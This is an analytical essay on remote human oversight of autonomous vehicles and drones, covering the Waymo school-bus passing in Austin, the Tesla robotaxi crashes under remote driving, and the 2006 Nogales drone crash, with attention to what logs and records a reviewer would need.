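The best public account is the preliminary report that the NTSB released on 3 March. The bus was heading west and had stopped in the right-hand lane of a street with two through-lanes each way and no median. Its red lights were strobing, and both its stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. It was about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. The sequence, as far as the NTSB gives it, was this:

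1. The Waymo car, heading east in the left through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

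Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a bus showing these signals.

The second and third steps may not have happened in the order listed. The NTSB puts both after the car stopped but doesn't say which came first. Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the question, but the NTSB doesn't make that link. If Shepardson is right, the software may have treated the other drivers' behaviour as a sign that the bus's signals were off, and the agent may have made the same mistake.

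Some news reports date the exchange to 14 January. The NTSB places it on 12 January and mentions a separate incident two days later, in which a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route.

### Who holds which record

Much of this table is inference, because the NTSB doesn't fully identify its sources. It cites "video evidence" for the vehicles' movements and notes that the bus had several outside cameras, including some on its stop arms. It doesn't say where it got the prompt and the reply, but they almost certainly came from Waymo, since no camera on a bus could have recorded them.

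| Fact | Likely record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The stop arms were out as the Waymo car passed | Stop-arm cameras | Austin's school district |
| The Waymo car stopped first, and others passed | Bus cameras, perhaps also the car's own | The district, Waymo |
| The ADS was driving | Vehicle log | Waymo |
| The wording of the prompt and the reply | Remote-operations log | Waymo |
| The agent was in Novi | Staffing or login records | Waymo |
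| The reply came after the fourth vehicle passed | Video matched against the log | The district, Waymo |

The district's camera footage is enough to prove the violation, but it doesn't show why it happened. The bus's video shows the car stop, wait and then drive on for no visible reason, much as an impatient human driver might. A DSSAD, which logs changes of control, would add little because the ADS was driving the whole time.

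If the video came from the bus, the last row of the table depends on matching clocks. The preliminary report gives no times for the prompt or the reply, so it doesn't show whether the agent answered after two seconds or twenty.

### What a reviewer still needs

NHTSA had asked Waymo for much of the relevant material five weeks before the exchange, as part of its investigation into earlier incidents. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency told Waymo to explain how the software or an agent decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. For each incident, it asked for the time of the car's request for help and all video of any remote assistance. It also asked for a rendering of the car's planned path next to the footage, from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a penalty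 of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

A reviewer of the January exchange would need the same material, and several things the letter doesn't expressly request:

- The images on the agent's screen and how late they arrived. Strobing lights are dark part of the time, so a still picture or a jerky video could show a bus with its lights apparently off. The stop arms should have stayed visible, unless the vehicles passing between the bus and the Waymo car hid them.
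- What the agent meant by "No". The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. The reply doesn't show which of them the agent was answering, or whether the screen offered "not sure" as a choice.
- The time the agent took, any limit on that time, and how many other requests were waiting. Three weeks earlier, the power cut in San Francisco had swamped Waymo's agents. Nothing public suggests a similar surge on the morning of 12 January.
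- The agent's training on school buses and Texas law. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) describes checks on agents' driving histories and tests for colour blindness and spatial recognition. Those are sensible ways to choose staff, but an agent can pass them all without ever having practised on a school bus seen through a robotaxi's cameras.
- The software's own estimate of whether the signals were active, before and after the reply.
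- Whether the software could reject the answer, and what it checked before it moved.

The software's own estimate of whether the signals were active would matter most in dividing responsibility. If it put the chance at 90 percent and drove on anyway, Waymo had built a system in which a single answer from an agent outweighs good evidence from the sensors. If it put the chance at 10 percent, the agent merely failed to catch a mistake the software was already making. The published facts fit either case, but the estimate was probably somewhere in between, since the car stopped to ask.

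### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Markey's 2026 investigation is a useful source on how these agents work in general, but it provides no further information about the agent in Novi. His staff asked seven companies 14 questions each about staffing, location, qualifications, delays and security.

Waymo was the only one with agents overseas. Its four centres are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo requires the overseas agents to hold a local driving licence, not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey calls this an "unprecedented safety risk" and asks whether the agent in the Austin case had a US licence. The agent probably did, being in Michigan. The wrong answer in Austin is therefore not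 a reason to object to overseas agents, though there may be other good reasons.

Senator Markey's staff also asked companies about delay. The longest one-way delays reported were 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 milliseconds at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established the equivalent threshold for remote assistance. The office suggests that the Austin agent may have received outdated information because of a slow connection.

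That seems unlikely. Data normally reaches Waymo's US agents in a fraction of a second, and the car was standing still in front of a bus whose stop arms stayed out the whole time. Even a picture five seconds old should have shown much the same scene. The figures for data travel time also leave out the time a request waits for a free agent and the time the agent spends looking, either of which could be much longer.

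The companies' refusal to disclose how often their agents step in matters more for Austin than the delays do. If Waymo's agents answer 10,000 questions about school buses in a month, one wrong answer would be an isolated mistake by the person in Novi, but if they answer only 50, it would mean the process is unsafe. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which number is closer to the truth.

Markey planned a bill that would set standards for agents' location, qualifications and delays, and include what his office called "robust reporting requirements". The reporting requirements would help most with a case like this one, if companies had to report wrong answers as well as the number of requests.

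### Agent error

The agent's answer was false, and in that sense a human error occurred. The bus was a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out.

The headline of *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, attributes to the NTSB a finding it hasn't made. The article itself is more careful and ends by reporting that the investigation is still under way. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't call the remote assistant's reply an error or name a cause, and it describes all aspects of the incident as still under investigation. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the inquiry would likely take 12 to 14 months, which would put its end in early 2027.

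Even if the NTSB eventually blames the agent, "human error" would be an inadequate explanation. Carelessly clicking "No" with a clear view of two extended stop arms would be a serious mistake. It would be much more forgivable if the agent saw a dim still picture, with traffic flowing past the bus and a dozen requests waiting. In that case, if the agent were retrained or dismissed, the next agent would still face the same poor picture and long queue.

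Elish's "moral crumple zone", the idea that blame falls on the nearest human operator, fits the Novi agent better than it fits Vasquez in Tempe. The agent could see only what Waymo's screen showed and was answering a question that Waymo's software had worded, whereas Vasquez could see the road, could brake and was barred from using her phone.

### A design that let one answer settle a legal duty

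The car needed the agent's help only to leave. It had already stopped, as the law required, and could have stayed where it was until the stop arms folded.

The agent answered a question about what kind of vehicle was ahead and what its lights were doing, not a request for permission to pass. A rule in Waymo's software turned "No" into a decision that the duty to remain stopped no longer applied. The agent may not have thought of the answer as a driving decision.

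Waymo says its remote agents advise the software, which does the driving. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". The newsletter Changing Lanes also describes them as people who give guidance in ambiguous situations, and calls the practice neither new nor particularly interesting. Under SAE's definitions, Waymo is right about Austin, because the ADS performed the whole driving task and nobody in Michigan touched a steering or speed control.

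But this makes it harder for Waymo to blame the agent. If the agent only advised, the ADS decided to pass the bus. Waymo, like the other companies, told Markey's office that its ADS can reject a suggestion, and on 12 January the ADS didn't reject this one. The car may have had little to check the answer against when it arrived, but that excuse is less convincing for the next few seconds, when the car was driving towards two extended stop signs and presumably getting a better view of them.

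Waymo could have treated a "No" more cautiously than a "Yes", because a wrong "No" can send a car past a bus just as a child steps out from in front of it, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait. The company could require a second agent to confirm any "No" about a school bus, or make the car stop again if its sensors detect an extended arm on the way past. Both would mean more waiting, more blocked traffic and more work for the agents, and the San Francisco power cut showed that cars can be too ready to wait for a human. These drawbacks seem small for school buses, since a bus usually finishes loading and moves off fairly soon.

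This explanation fits the published facts better than the other two. It would be less convincing if Waymo's logs showed that the software ran a serious check after the reply and that the check failed because of something unusual, such as a blocked camera.

### A known pattern

Waymo had known for months that its cars were passing school buses, and it had told regulators before the exchange with the agent in Novi that it had fixed the problem.

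| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it, the first case that Waymo traces to the new software |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks about 19 passings that Austin's school district has documented |
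| 1 December | The district counts a 20th citation |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | The agent in Novi answers "No" |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens its investigation, with Austin's count at about two dozen |
| 9 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

None of the Austin cars hit anyone, but some of their passes were more than technical violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

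Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form companies use to report a defect. Waymo's software is designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The fix made the software prioritize staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended arm over keeping out of its way.

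Koopman has asked whether the passings were a new problem or an old one that Waymo had missed. The recall report suggests some of each. Waymo says this particular behaviour appeared only with the August release, but its engineers found it while studying "increased rates" of passings, so some passings must have happened before the increase. The company linked only 12 citations to the defect, the last of them on 14 November, whereas Austin alone had counted 20 by the start of December. At least eight citations therefore had another cause, or Waymo hadn't traced them.

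The 12 January incident doesn't look like the recalled defect. That defect made cars drive on without requesting help, whereas this car stayed still until it received an answer. The recall fix may have worked as intended and left a different weakness in place. Waymo also wrote that the November update contained "other enhancements" around school buses, but didn't describe them. If the prompt to remote assistance was one of them, the update had replaced a software error with a human one. A reviewer should find out when Waymo introduced that prompt.

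Waymo appears to have known that its cars had trouble reading the signals on their own. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company met the school district in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". A few weeks later, a remote agent wrongly answered "No" when asked whether signals were active.

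The charge that Waymo failed to correct a known problem is therefore well supported for the overall pattern but only partly supported for this exchange. In November, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later, but the cars kept running at school times.

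Five of the 19 passings came in November, after Waymo began its update, but the update didn't reach every car until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. The 20th citation and the January incidents are much harder to excuse, because by then Waymo had good reason to doubt its fix and the district was asking it to pause service for a few hours a day. Koopman points out that the company could also have put safety operators in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

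Waymo argues that its cars handle stopped school buses better than human drivers do. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that they handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles also passed the bus, but only the Waymo car stopped first. Koopman, by contrast, roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Checking either claim requires knowing how many times Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped school bus in Austin. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for data on its cars' encounters.

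The query NHTSA opened in November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency says that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Austin's figures alone don't show this. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 passings in the city, 19 of them before the end of November. NHTSA must be counting later incidents, other cities or cases that only Waymo had recorded.

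Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to detect the violation. Austin's buses have cameras that can record violations, while reports from Atlanta have depended on people who happened to see a robotaxi pass a bus. Waymo found the 22 September 2025 case through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it.

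## Tesla robotaxi crashes under remote driving, 2025 and 2026

The Waymo agent in Novi answered a question, and the car's software did the driving. Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the car themselves. By late 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes to NHTSA in which a robotaxi hit something while remote staff were driving it.

| Month | Place | Speed (mph) | What the car hit | Who was in it | Does the report's driver field show a remote driver? |
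|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | Safety operator | No |
| January 2026 | Austin | 9 | Temporary barricade at a construction site | Safety operator | No |
| May 2026 | Houston | 2 | Tree stump on a grassy slope | No passenger | Yes |
| August 2026 | Dallas | 0.4 | Parked SUV | No passenger | Yes |
| August 2026 | Austin | 1 | Dumpster in an alley | No passenger | Yes |

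UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports the two August crashes, citing Electrek's reading of NHTSA's September data. In late November, the newsletter Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) still counted five crashes under remote driving, among 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes. Tesla began removing its safety operators (it calls them safety monitors) in January 2026, so the last three cars were probably empty.

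WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* reports a minor injury to the safety operator in the first crash, and the others damaged only property. All the crashes are useful here because control passed from software to a remote human shortly before impact, which a reader of the public reports can easily miss.

### "Verified Engaged" with a human driving

Tesla reported all five crashes with its ADS "Verified Engaged", according to Motorhead. Anyone who sorted the data by that label would attribute all five to the software. A separate field gives the type of driver or operator, but the Houston crash was the first for which Tesla entered a remote driver there. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a website's copy of the federal record, shows "None" in that field for the January report. For the first two crashes, only the written narrative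 shows that a human was driving.

In the Houston report, the narrative is less clear than the driver field about whether a human was driving remotely. The driver field is "Remote (Commercial / Test)", but Tesla wrote in the narrative, which Platform Aeronaut also reproduces, that the ADS "was being supported remotely" and that a "remote assistance operator" was recovering the car. SAE uses "assistance" to mean advice. Motorhead claims that all five narratives describe a human driving. That goes slightly beyond Tesla's words for Houston, though the driver field makes it the most likely reading. The car's log would settle the question by showing whether the operator's commands went to the planning software or straight to the controls.

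Other entries conflict too. According to the narrative for the January crash, the remote driver "proceeded straight on the street", but the field for the car's movement is "Lane / Road Departure". Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) found a similar conflict in a June crash that involved no remote driver. Tesla wrote that its car had come to a stop, but listed it as "Backing". NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the data, cautions that reports may be incomplete or unverified.

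### Seventeen narratives at once

The public couldn't read Tesla's narratives until May 2026 because Tesla had redacted every one as confidential business information, arguing that publication would cause it financial harm. Electrek reports that no other ADS operator did this, and that Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility all filed detailed accounts.

In mid-May, NHTSA's data began to include narratives for all 17 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported by then. TechCrunch, whose *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* drew attention to the remote drivers, could not establish why Tesla had stopped withholding the narratives. Tesla seems to have made the decision before May, since it submitted the public version of the January report in March, with a note that only the redactions had changed.

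Most of the narratives were favourable to Tesla. Electrek, which had criticised Tesla's secrecy for a year, concluded that inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes by hitting Tesla's cars from behind or from the side. EVwire, which is much friendlier to the company, described several crashes in which another vehicle, a scooter or a pedicab ran into a stationary Tesla.

The redactions had also hidden the remote drivers' involvement, which probably made the software look worse than it should have in those two crashes. Without that information, a report that a robotaxi hit a fence at 8 mph with its ADS "Verified Engaged" suggests that the car couldn't detect the fence. The release didn't include crashes under Tesla's driver assistance, such as the one in Clute.

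### The handovers before the fence

The July 2025 crash happened within weeks of the service's launch. The published narrative supports this sequence:

| Step | Who had control | Chance to prevent the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS cannot move forward from a stop on a street | ADS | It was stationary and could have stayed there |
| The safety operator asks Tesla's remote team for help | ADS, still stationary | The safety operator could have waited, or perhaps moved the car by hand |
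| A remote driver takes control, gradually speeds up and turns left | Remote driver | She could have braked or steered away; the safety operator may have been able to stop the car |

The car then mounted the kerb and hit the fence. The request for help did not change who controlled the car, but it brought in a person who could see the street only through cameras.

The remote driver had the most direct chance to prevent the crash because she chose the speed and direction. From the narrative alone, the mistake was hers, but how bad it was depends on what she could see. If her screen showed the fence clearly, she drove into it through carelessness or poor skill. If the kerb was below the camera's view or the picture froze, much of the fault lies with the equipment Tesla gave her.

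The ADS failed in the ordinary sense that it got stuck, but it stopped safely, as Level 4 software should. Motorhead uses the takeovers to question whether Tesla's robotaxis are really Level 4, but concedes that the takeovers don't disqualify them. That concession seems right to me for the fence crash, because the ADS had already stopped the car before the remote operator took over.

The published reports don't show whether automatic braking stayed available after the handover. On the Uber test car that crashed in Tempe, Volvo's automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system drove, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a safety feature works in every mode.

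The safety operator had the best view. If the car accelerated gently, at 1 m/s², it would have taken about 3.6 seconds and 6.4 metres to reach 8 mph. For much of that time the manoeuvre might have looked normal, since turning left is a sensible way round something blocking the lane. The operator would then have had perhaps a second or two to realise that the remote driver was heading for the kerb.

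Whether the safety operator could use that time depends partly on where they were sitting. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts a safety operator "behind the wheel" in both of the early crashes. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025), written at the launch, mentions only a human observer "in the front seat", which could be the passenger seat. TechSpot describes a kill switch that the safety operator could use to override the system. An operator in the passenger seat can stop the car with a switch but has no brake pedal and can't easily steer.

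In the January handover, the ADS was driving straight when the safety operator asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver took over once the car had stopped. Tesla did not report who stopped it. If the safety operator did, there was an override before the remote driver took over, and Tesla left it out of its report.

### What the narrative leaves out

A reviewer would need at least these records to go further:

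- Every steering, accelerator and brake command, as the remote driver's station sent it and as the car received it. A brake command that left the station and never arrived points to the connection. One that nobody sent points to the driver.
- The pictures on the remote driver's screens, with the delay of each frame. High-resolution footage saved in the car can show a kerb that a compressed picture didn't. The researcher Noah Goodall told WIRED that the crashes raise questions about the remote driver's view, its resolution and its latency (the delay).
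- The moment the car accepted her control, and the moment she gave it up. A command sent before acceptance should have had no effect.
- The speed limit in force. Tesla's cap for remote drivers is 10 mph, so the 8 and 9 mph crashes happened within the rules.
- The safety operator's seat, controls and instructions, with any press of the switch or the brake. An operator who believed that the remote driver was in charge might reasonably have hesitated.

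The speed limit greatly affects stopping distance when a remote driver sees the road after a delay. With a one-second reaction time, a further 0.3 seconds of total delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 5.6 metres to stop from 8 mph and about 1.2 metres from 2 mph, the cap on Waymo's recovery tool.

NHTSA already treats this kind of delay as a safety question. Its *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) opened an inquiry, covering about 2.6 million Teslas, into a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone. One of the agency's concerns was that a slow connection lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.

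### How far a delay moves the car

At 9 mph, the speed of the January crash, a car covers about 4 metres a second. If the picture reaches the remote driver 0.3 seconds late, the car is 1.2 metres closer to the barricade than it looks on her screen. The car keeps moving while her brake command travels back. Tesla hasn't disclosed its delays, so 0.3 seconds is only an illustration.

The same delay explains much less in the slower crashes. During it, the car would have moved only 27 centimetres in Houston, 13 in the Austin alley and 5 in Dallas. A driver passing a parked SUV at 0.4 mph has plenty of time to stop if she can see the gap closing. I therefore suspect the camera view more than the connection in those three crashes, and Tesla described the Houston stump as "hidden".

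A reviewer can also infer a delay that never happened if the car's clock and the station's clock disagree. If the car is travelling at 9 mph and its clock runs half a second ahead of the station's, every command from the station will appear 2 metres out of place.

The cure is to find an event that both logs contain. The handover is a good one, because the station sends a command and the car sends back an acceptance. Here is an invented example, with times in seconds:

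| Event | Station's clock | Car's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Station sends the command to take control | 10.00 | |
| Car receives it | | 10.65 |
| Car sends its acceptance | | 10.70 |
| Station receives the acceptance | 10.35 | |

The outward message seems to take 0.65 seconds. The reply seems to take minus 0.35, as if it had arrived before the car sent it. If the real delay is the same in both directions, then:

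delay + clock difference = 0.65

delay − clock difference = −0.35

Adding the two lines gives a delay of 0.15 seconds each way. Subtracting them shows that the car's clock is 0.50 seconds ahead.

Suppose the car's clock is 0.5 seconds ahead of the station's. The car records the impact at 42.00, and the station records the remote driver braking at 41.60, which is 42.10 on the car's clock. She therefore braked 0.1 seconds after the impact. If the offset were ignored, it would seem that she braked 0.4 seconds before the impact, about 1.6 metres short of the barricade, and that the car did not respond.

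The reviewer shouldn't blame her for that yet. Suppose the station's recording of her screen shows the jolt of the impact at 41.75. The impact happened at 41.50 on the station's clock, so her picture was 0.25 seconds old. When she braked at 41.60, the car had already hit the barricade, but her screen still showed the scene from 41.35, when the car was 60 centimetres away.

One weakness of the method is that it assumes equal delays in both directions. If the whole 0.30 seconds of travel fell on one leg, the calculated clock difference would be wrong by 0.15 seconds, in which time a car at 9 mph moves 60 centimetres. Clocks also drift, so a careful reviewer repeats the calculation with a later exchange, such as the one that ends the remote session. The published crash reports can't be used for these calculations because they give times only to the minute.

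### How well people drive from a distance

The best field evidence on remote drivers comes from Las Vegas, where the company Vay runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 Vay trainees between August 2023 and December 2024. The trainees sat at a station with three screens, a headset, a steering wheel and pedals, and drove real cars on public streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight without rain. A safety driver in each car could override them by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel.

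Safety drivers intervened 183 times over 14,292 kilometres, or about once every 78 kilometres, because the trainee had made a mistake or failed to react. Interventions were most frequent in trainees' first 200 kilometres, when typical mistakes included braking late for traffic signs and getting impatient with other road users. Interventions fell significantly with experience.

These were interventions, and nobody can know how many of them prevented a crash. Hans and Adamy also left out interventions caused by technical failures or other road users. The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of human error but understates how often remote driving went wrong. Vay, Hans's employer, supported the research.

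A companion study by Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, found that drivers' vehicle control kept improving up to about 600 kilometres of experience. Their average speed rose mainly over the first 300 kilometres and levelled off from 400, at 0.35 to 0.42 kilometres a minute (roughly 13 to 16 mph). Detailed training on the area where they would work had clear advantages over other methods. Some of the improvement with distance could be due to weaker trainees dropping out rather than to learning.

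Vay's remote drivers drive whole trips, while Tesla's take over a stuck car, apparently for a short distance, in a place where the software could not continue. If each rescue covers 50 metres, a remote driver would need 4,000 rescues to reach the 200 kilometres at which Vay's trainees became noticeably safer. Tesla could make up the difference with other training, so a reviewer should ask about the remote driver's experience as well as requesting the log.

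Vay's system also shows the driver the current delay, and the car can move to a safer state if the delay passes a set threshold. A record of that display would show whether the driver knew the video was delayed. The companion study used data that the cars recorded once a second. That rate is enough to count harsh braking over hundreds of kilometres, but it is too coarse to reconstruct how a car hit a barricade at 9 mph, because the car moves 4 metres between readings.

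### Five crashes out of how many?

Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek notes, because companies don't file crash reports for interventions that end well. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote drivers take over, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate, just as they can't calculate how often Waymo's agents answer wrongly. If Tesla's remote drivers have taken over 50,000 times, for example, remote driving might be a good way to free a stuck car.

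The fleet's total mileage doesn't give a crash rate for remote driving. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, or about one every 80,000 miles, but the software drove almost all of that distance. Remote drivers may have covered only a few miles of it, at walking pace and in awkward places.

Electrek also emphasizes the Houston crash because Tesla had only three active cars there. With so few cars, a single collision with a tree stump can make a city's crash rate look high.

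Motorhead compares Tesla with Waymo and Zoox, whose more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021 include none with a remote human driving. Waymo has none because its policy is for remote staff to give advice instead of driving, so its record is not evidence of how well they would drive.

Even if the number of remote takeovers were known, the crash rate would remain uncertain. Five crashes in 5,000 takeovers would suggest a rate of one in 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 3,100 to one in 430. Five is also a minimum, because the first two crashes were identified only from Tesla's narratives mentioning a remote driver, and similar crashes would be missed if their narratives left this out.

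Tesla says it logs every remote action, so it could publish the number of takeovers, the distance driven in each and how many ended in contact of any kind. A fair comparison would also need the risk of instead leaving the robotaxi blocking the street until somebody arrives to move it.

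## Nogales, 2006: a drone whose pilot cut its engine

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a surveillance drone crashed in the Arizona desert after its pilot moved control from one console to another in the same room. The drone, a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan, belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it under contract. It came down about ten nautical miles northwest of Nogales airport, within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody. In its first investigation of an accident involving an unmanned aircraft, the NTSB (2007) issued 22 safety recommendations.

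The equipment is long out of date, and the crash doesn't show how current software behaves. But the records document a failed handover almost second by second, and the drone then flew a route people had programmed before the emergency.

### One lever with two jobs

The control station at Libby Army Airfield had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the drone from the first, while a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever". According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the lever's function depended on which console was being used to fly the drone.

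| Lever position | On the flying console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air | Closes the iris |

The camera lever was usually in the middle position for filming, which would stop the engine if the second console took over. To prevent this, the checklist required the pilot to match the second console's levers to the first's before switching.

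The consoles had frozen twice that day before take-off. A technician swapped the main processor cards between them, which seemed to fix the problem, and the drone left nearly two hours late. The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 a.m. Shortly afterwards, a screen on the first console went blank and came back with frozen data. The agent gave up the second console and left the station. At some point the pilot phoned his instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. He then switched to the second console, where the lever was still in the middle. He said later that he didn't use the checklist because he was in a "hurry".

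### What the recordings added to the crew's accounts

The station saved telemetry, the data the drone sent down, in computer files. It also recorded telemetry, status messages and video on cassettes. Investigators reviewed the files and played back the tapes at a General Atomics facility three weeks after the crash.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the stop position |
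| 03:33:01 | An engine-failure warning appears on a display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears; the drone pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | The drone starts a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all telemetry and video |

The lever entry explains why the engine stopped and is consistent with the pilot's admission that he hadn't matched the controls. He also said he saw the drone losing height and didn't know why. That is believable even though the log proves that the computer displayed a warning four seconds after the switch. The crew's accounts show that nobody understood the warning. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP, the upper screen on the second console wasn't showing engine data, which a camera operator doesn't need. The lower screen mixed the engine warning with others in no order of urgency, and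 every fault set off the same tone. The technician heard the tone and thought it meant they had lost the satellite link.

The pilot and the technician disagreed about what happened next. The pilot said he decided to shut down the ground data terminal, the equipment that linked the station to the drone, so that the drone would start its emergency route. The technician said the pilot told him the second console had frozen too. The technician said he then told the pilot that they had to cut the link, and switched off the terminal's circuit breaker himself.

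The telemetry showed that the second console was working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Cutting the link made a restart impossible. All data stopped at 03:35:03, probably because the technician switched off the terminal, but the published timeline doesn't list the shutdown. Investigators could establish what the lever did to within a second, but nobody recorded the conversation that led to the shutdown, so they had to rely on memories of who decided to cut the link.

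The record of the rest of the flight had to come from radar. With the engine stopped, the drone ran on its battery and shut down equipment to save power, including the transponder, which sends an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic controllers. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts the loss of the transponder at about 03:33 and says that controllers received occasional plain radar reflections until about 03:39. But the NTSB's brief says the controller lost the transponder code at 03:39:45, while a monitoring centre in California received the drone's last altitude signal at 03:35.

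The brief may have treated two separate losses as one, or the clocks may have differed, which is also a problem with Tesla's remote drivers. A reviewer who relied only on the latest time could conclude that the transponder had power for several minutes longer than it probably did.

The positions are also easy to misread. The brief gives the last radar contact as 31.34 N, 110.56 W, which matches the crash site almost exactly if read as degrees and minutes but is about 27 miles from the wreck if read as decimal degrees.

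### The lost-link route

A lost-link route is a path that a drone flies by itself when it stops receiving commands. People choose it in advance, and the drone's computer follows it until somebody restores the connection. On this Predator B it worked in three steps:

1. The drone turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds. It skipped this step if it was already above the preset altitude or within 200 feet of it.
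2. It flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles away along that heading, at the preset altitude.
3. It followed a series of stored points and altitudes. It couldn't land by itself, so if nobody restored the link it would eventually run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

These steps suit a drone that has lost its radio link but still has a working engine. The NTSB found from telemetry and radar that the drone began its lost-link route, but it was gliding. It sank below the antenna's line of sight, so neither the main station nor a mobile backup could reach it. The drone had also shut down its backup satellite link.

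Several people had shaped the route before the emergency. A contractor, Organizational Strategies, chose the points using a website of satellite pictures, some of which were one to three years old. CBP checked the points on the same website, and neither checked in any other way that the points weren't over populated areas. A pilot other than the accident pilot set up the flight and entered a starting altitude of 9,000 feet and a heading of 260 degrees. During the flight, one of the pilots moved the first point to the same place as the second. The accident pilot could have changed any of these settings, but he may not have known what they were.

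The 9,000-foot setting was a mistake. The drone operated at about 15,000 feet, in a reserved band of airspace between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, and the procedure the pilot had in mind would have made it climb to 15,000. With 9,000 feet stored, even a drone with a working engine would have skipped the climb and descended out of the reserved band. The NTSB found that pilots didn't know the drone's actual initial path in lost-link mode or what could happen if the altitude was set wrong. The setting probably made little difference that night, since a drone without engine power couldn't have held either altitude.

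A log covering only the last 20 minutes would show the drone turning and descending but contain nothing about the contractor who picked the points. Investigators learned about the 9,000-foot entry because the recordings included the mission setup. Anyone reviewing a pre-programmed route therefore needs both the incident log and a record of who chose, approved and last changed each point. Outsiders can't fully review the Nogales route because CBP treated the details of its routes as security sensitive.

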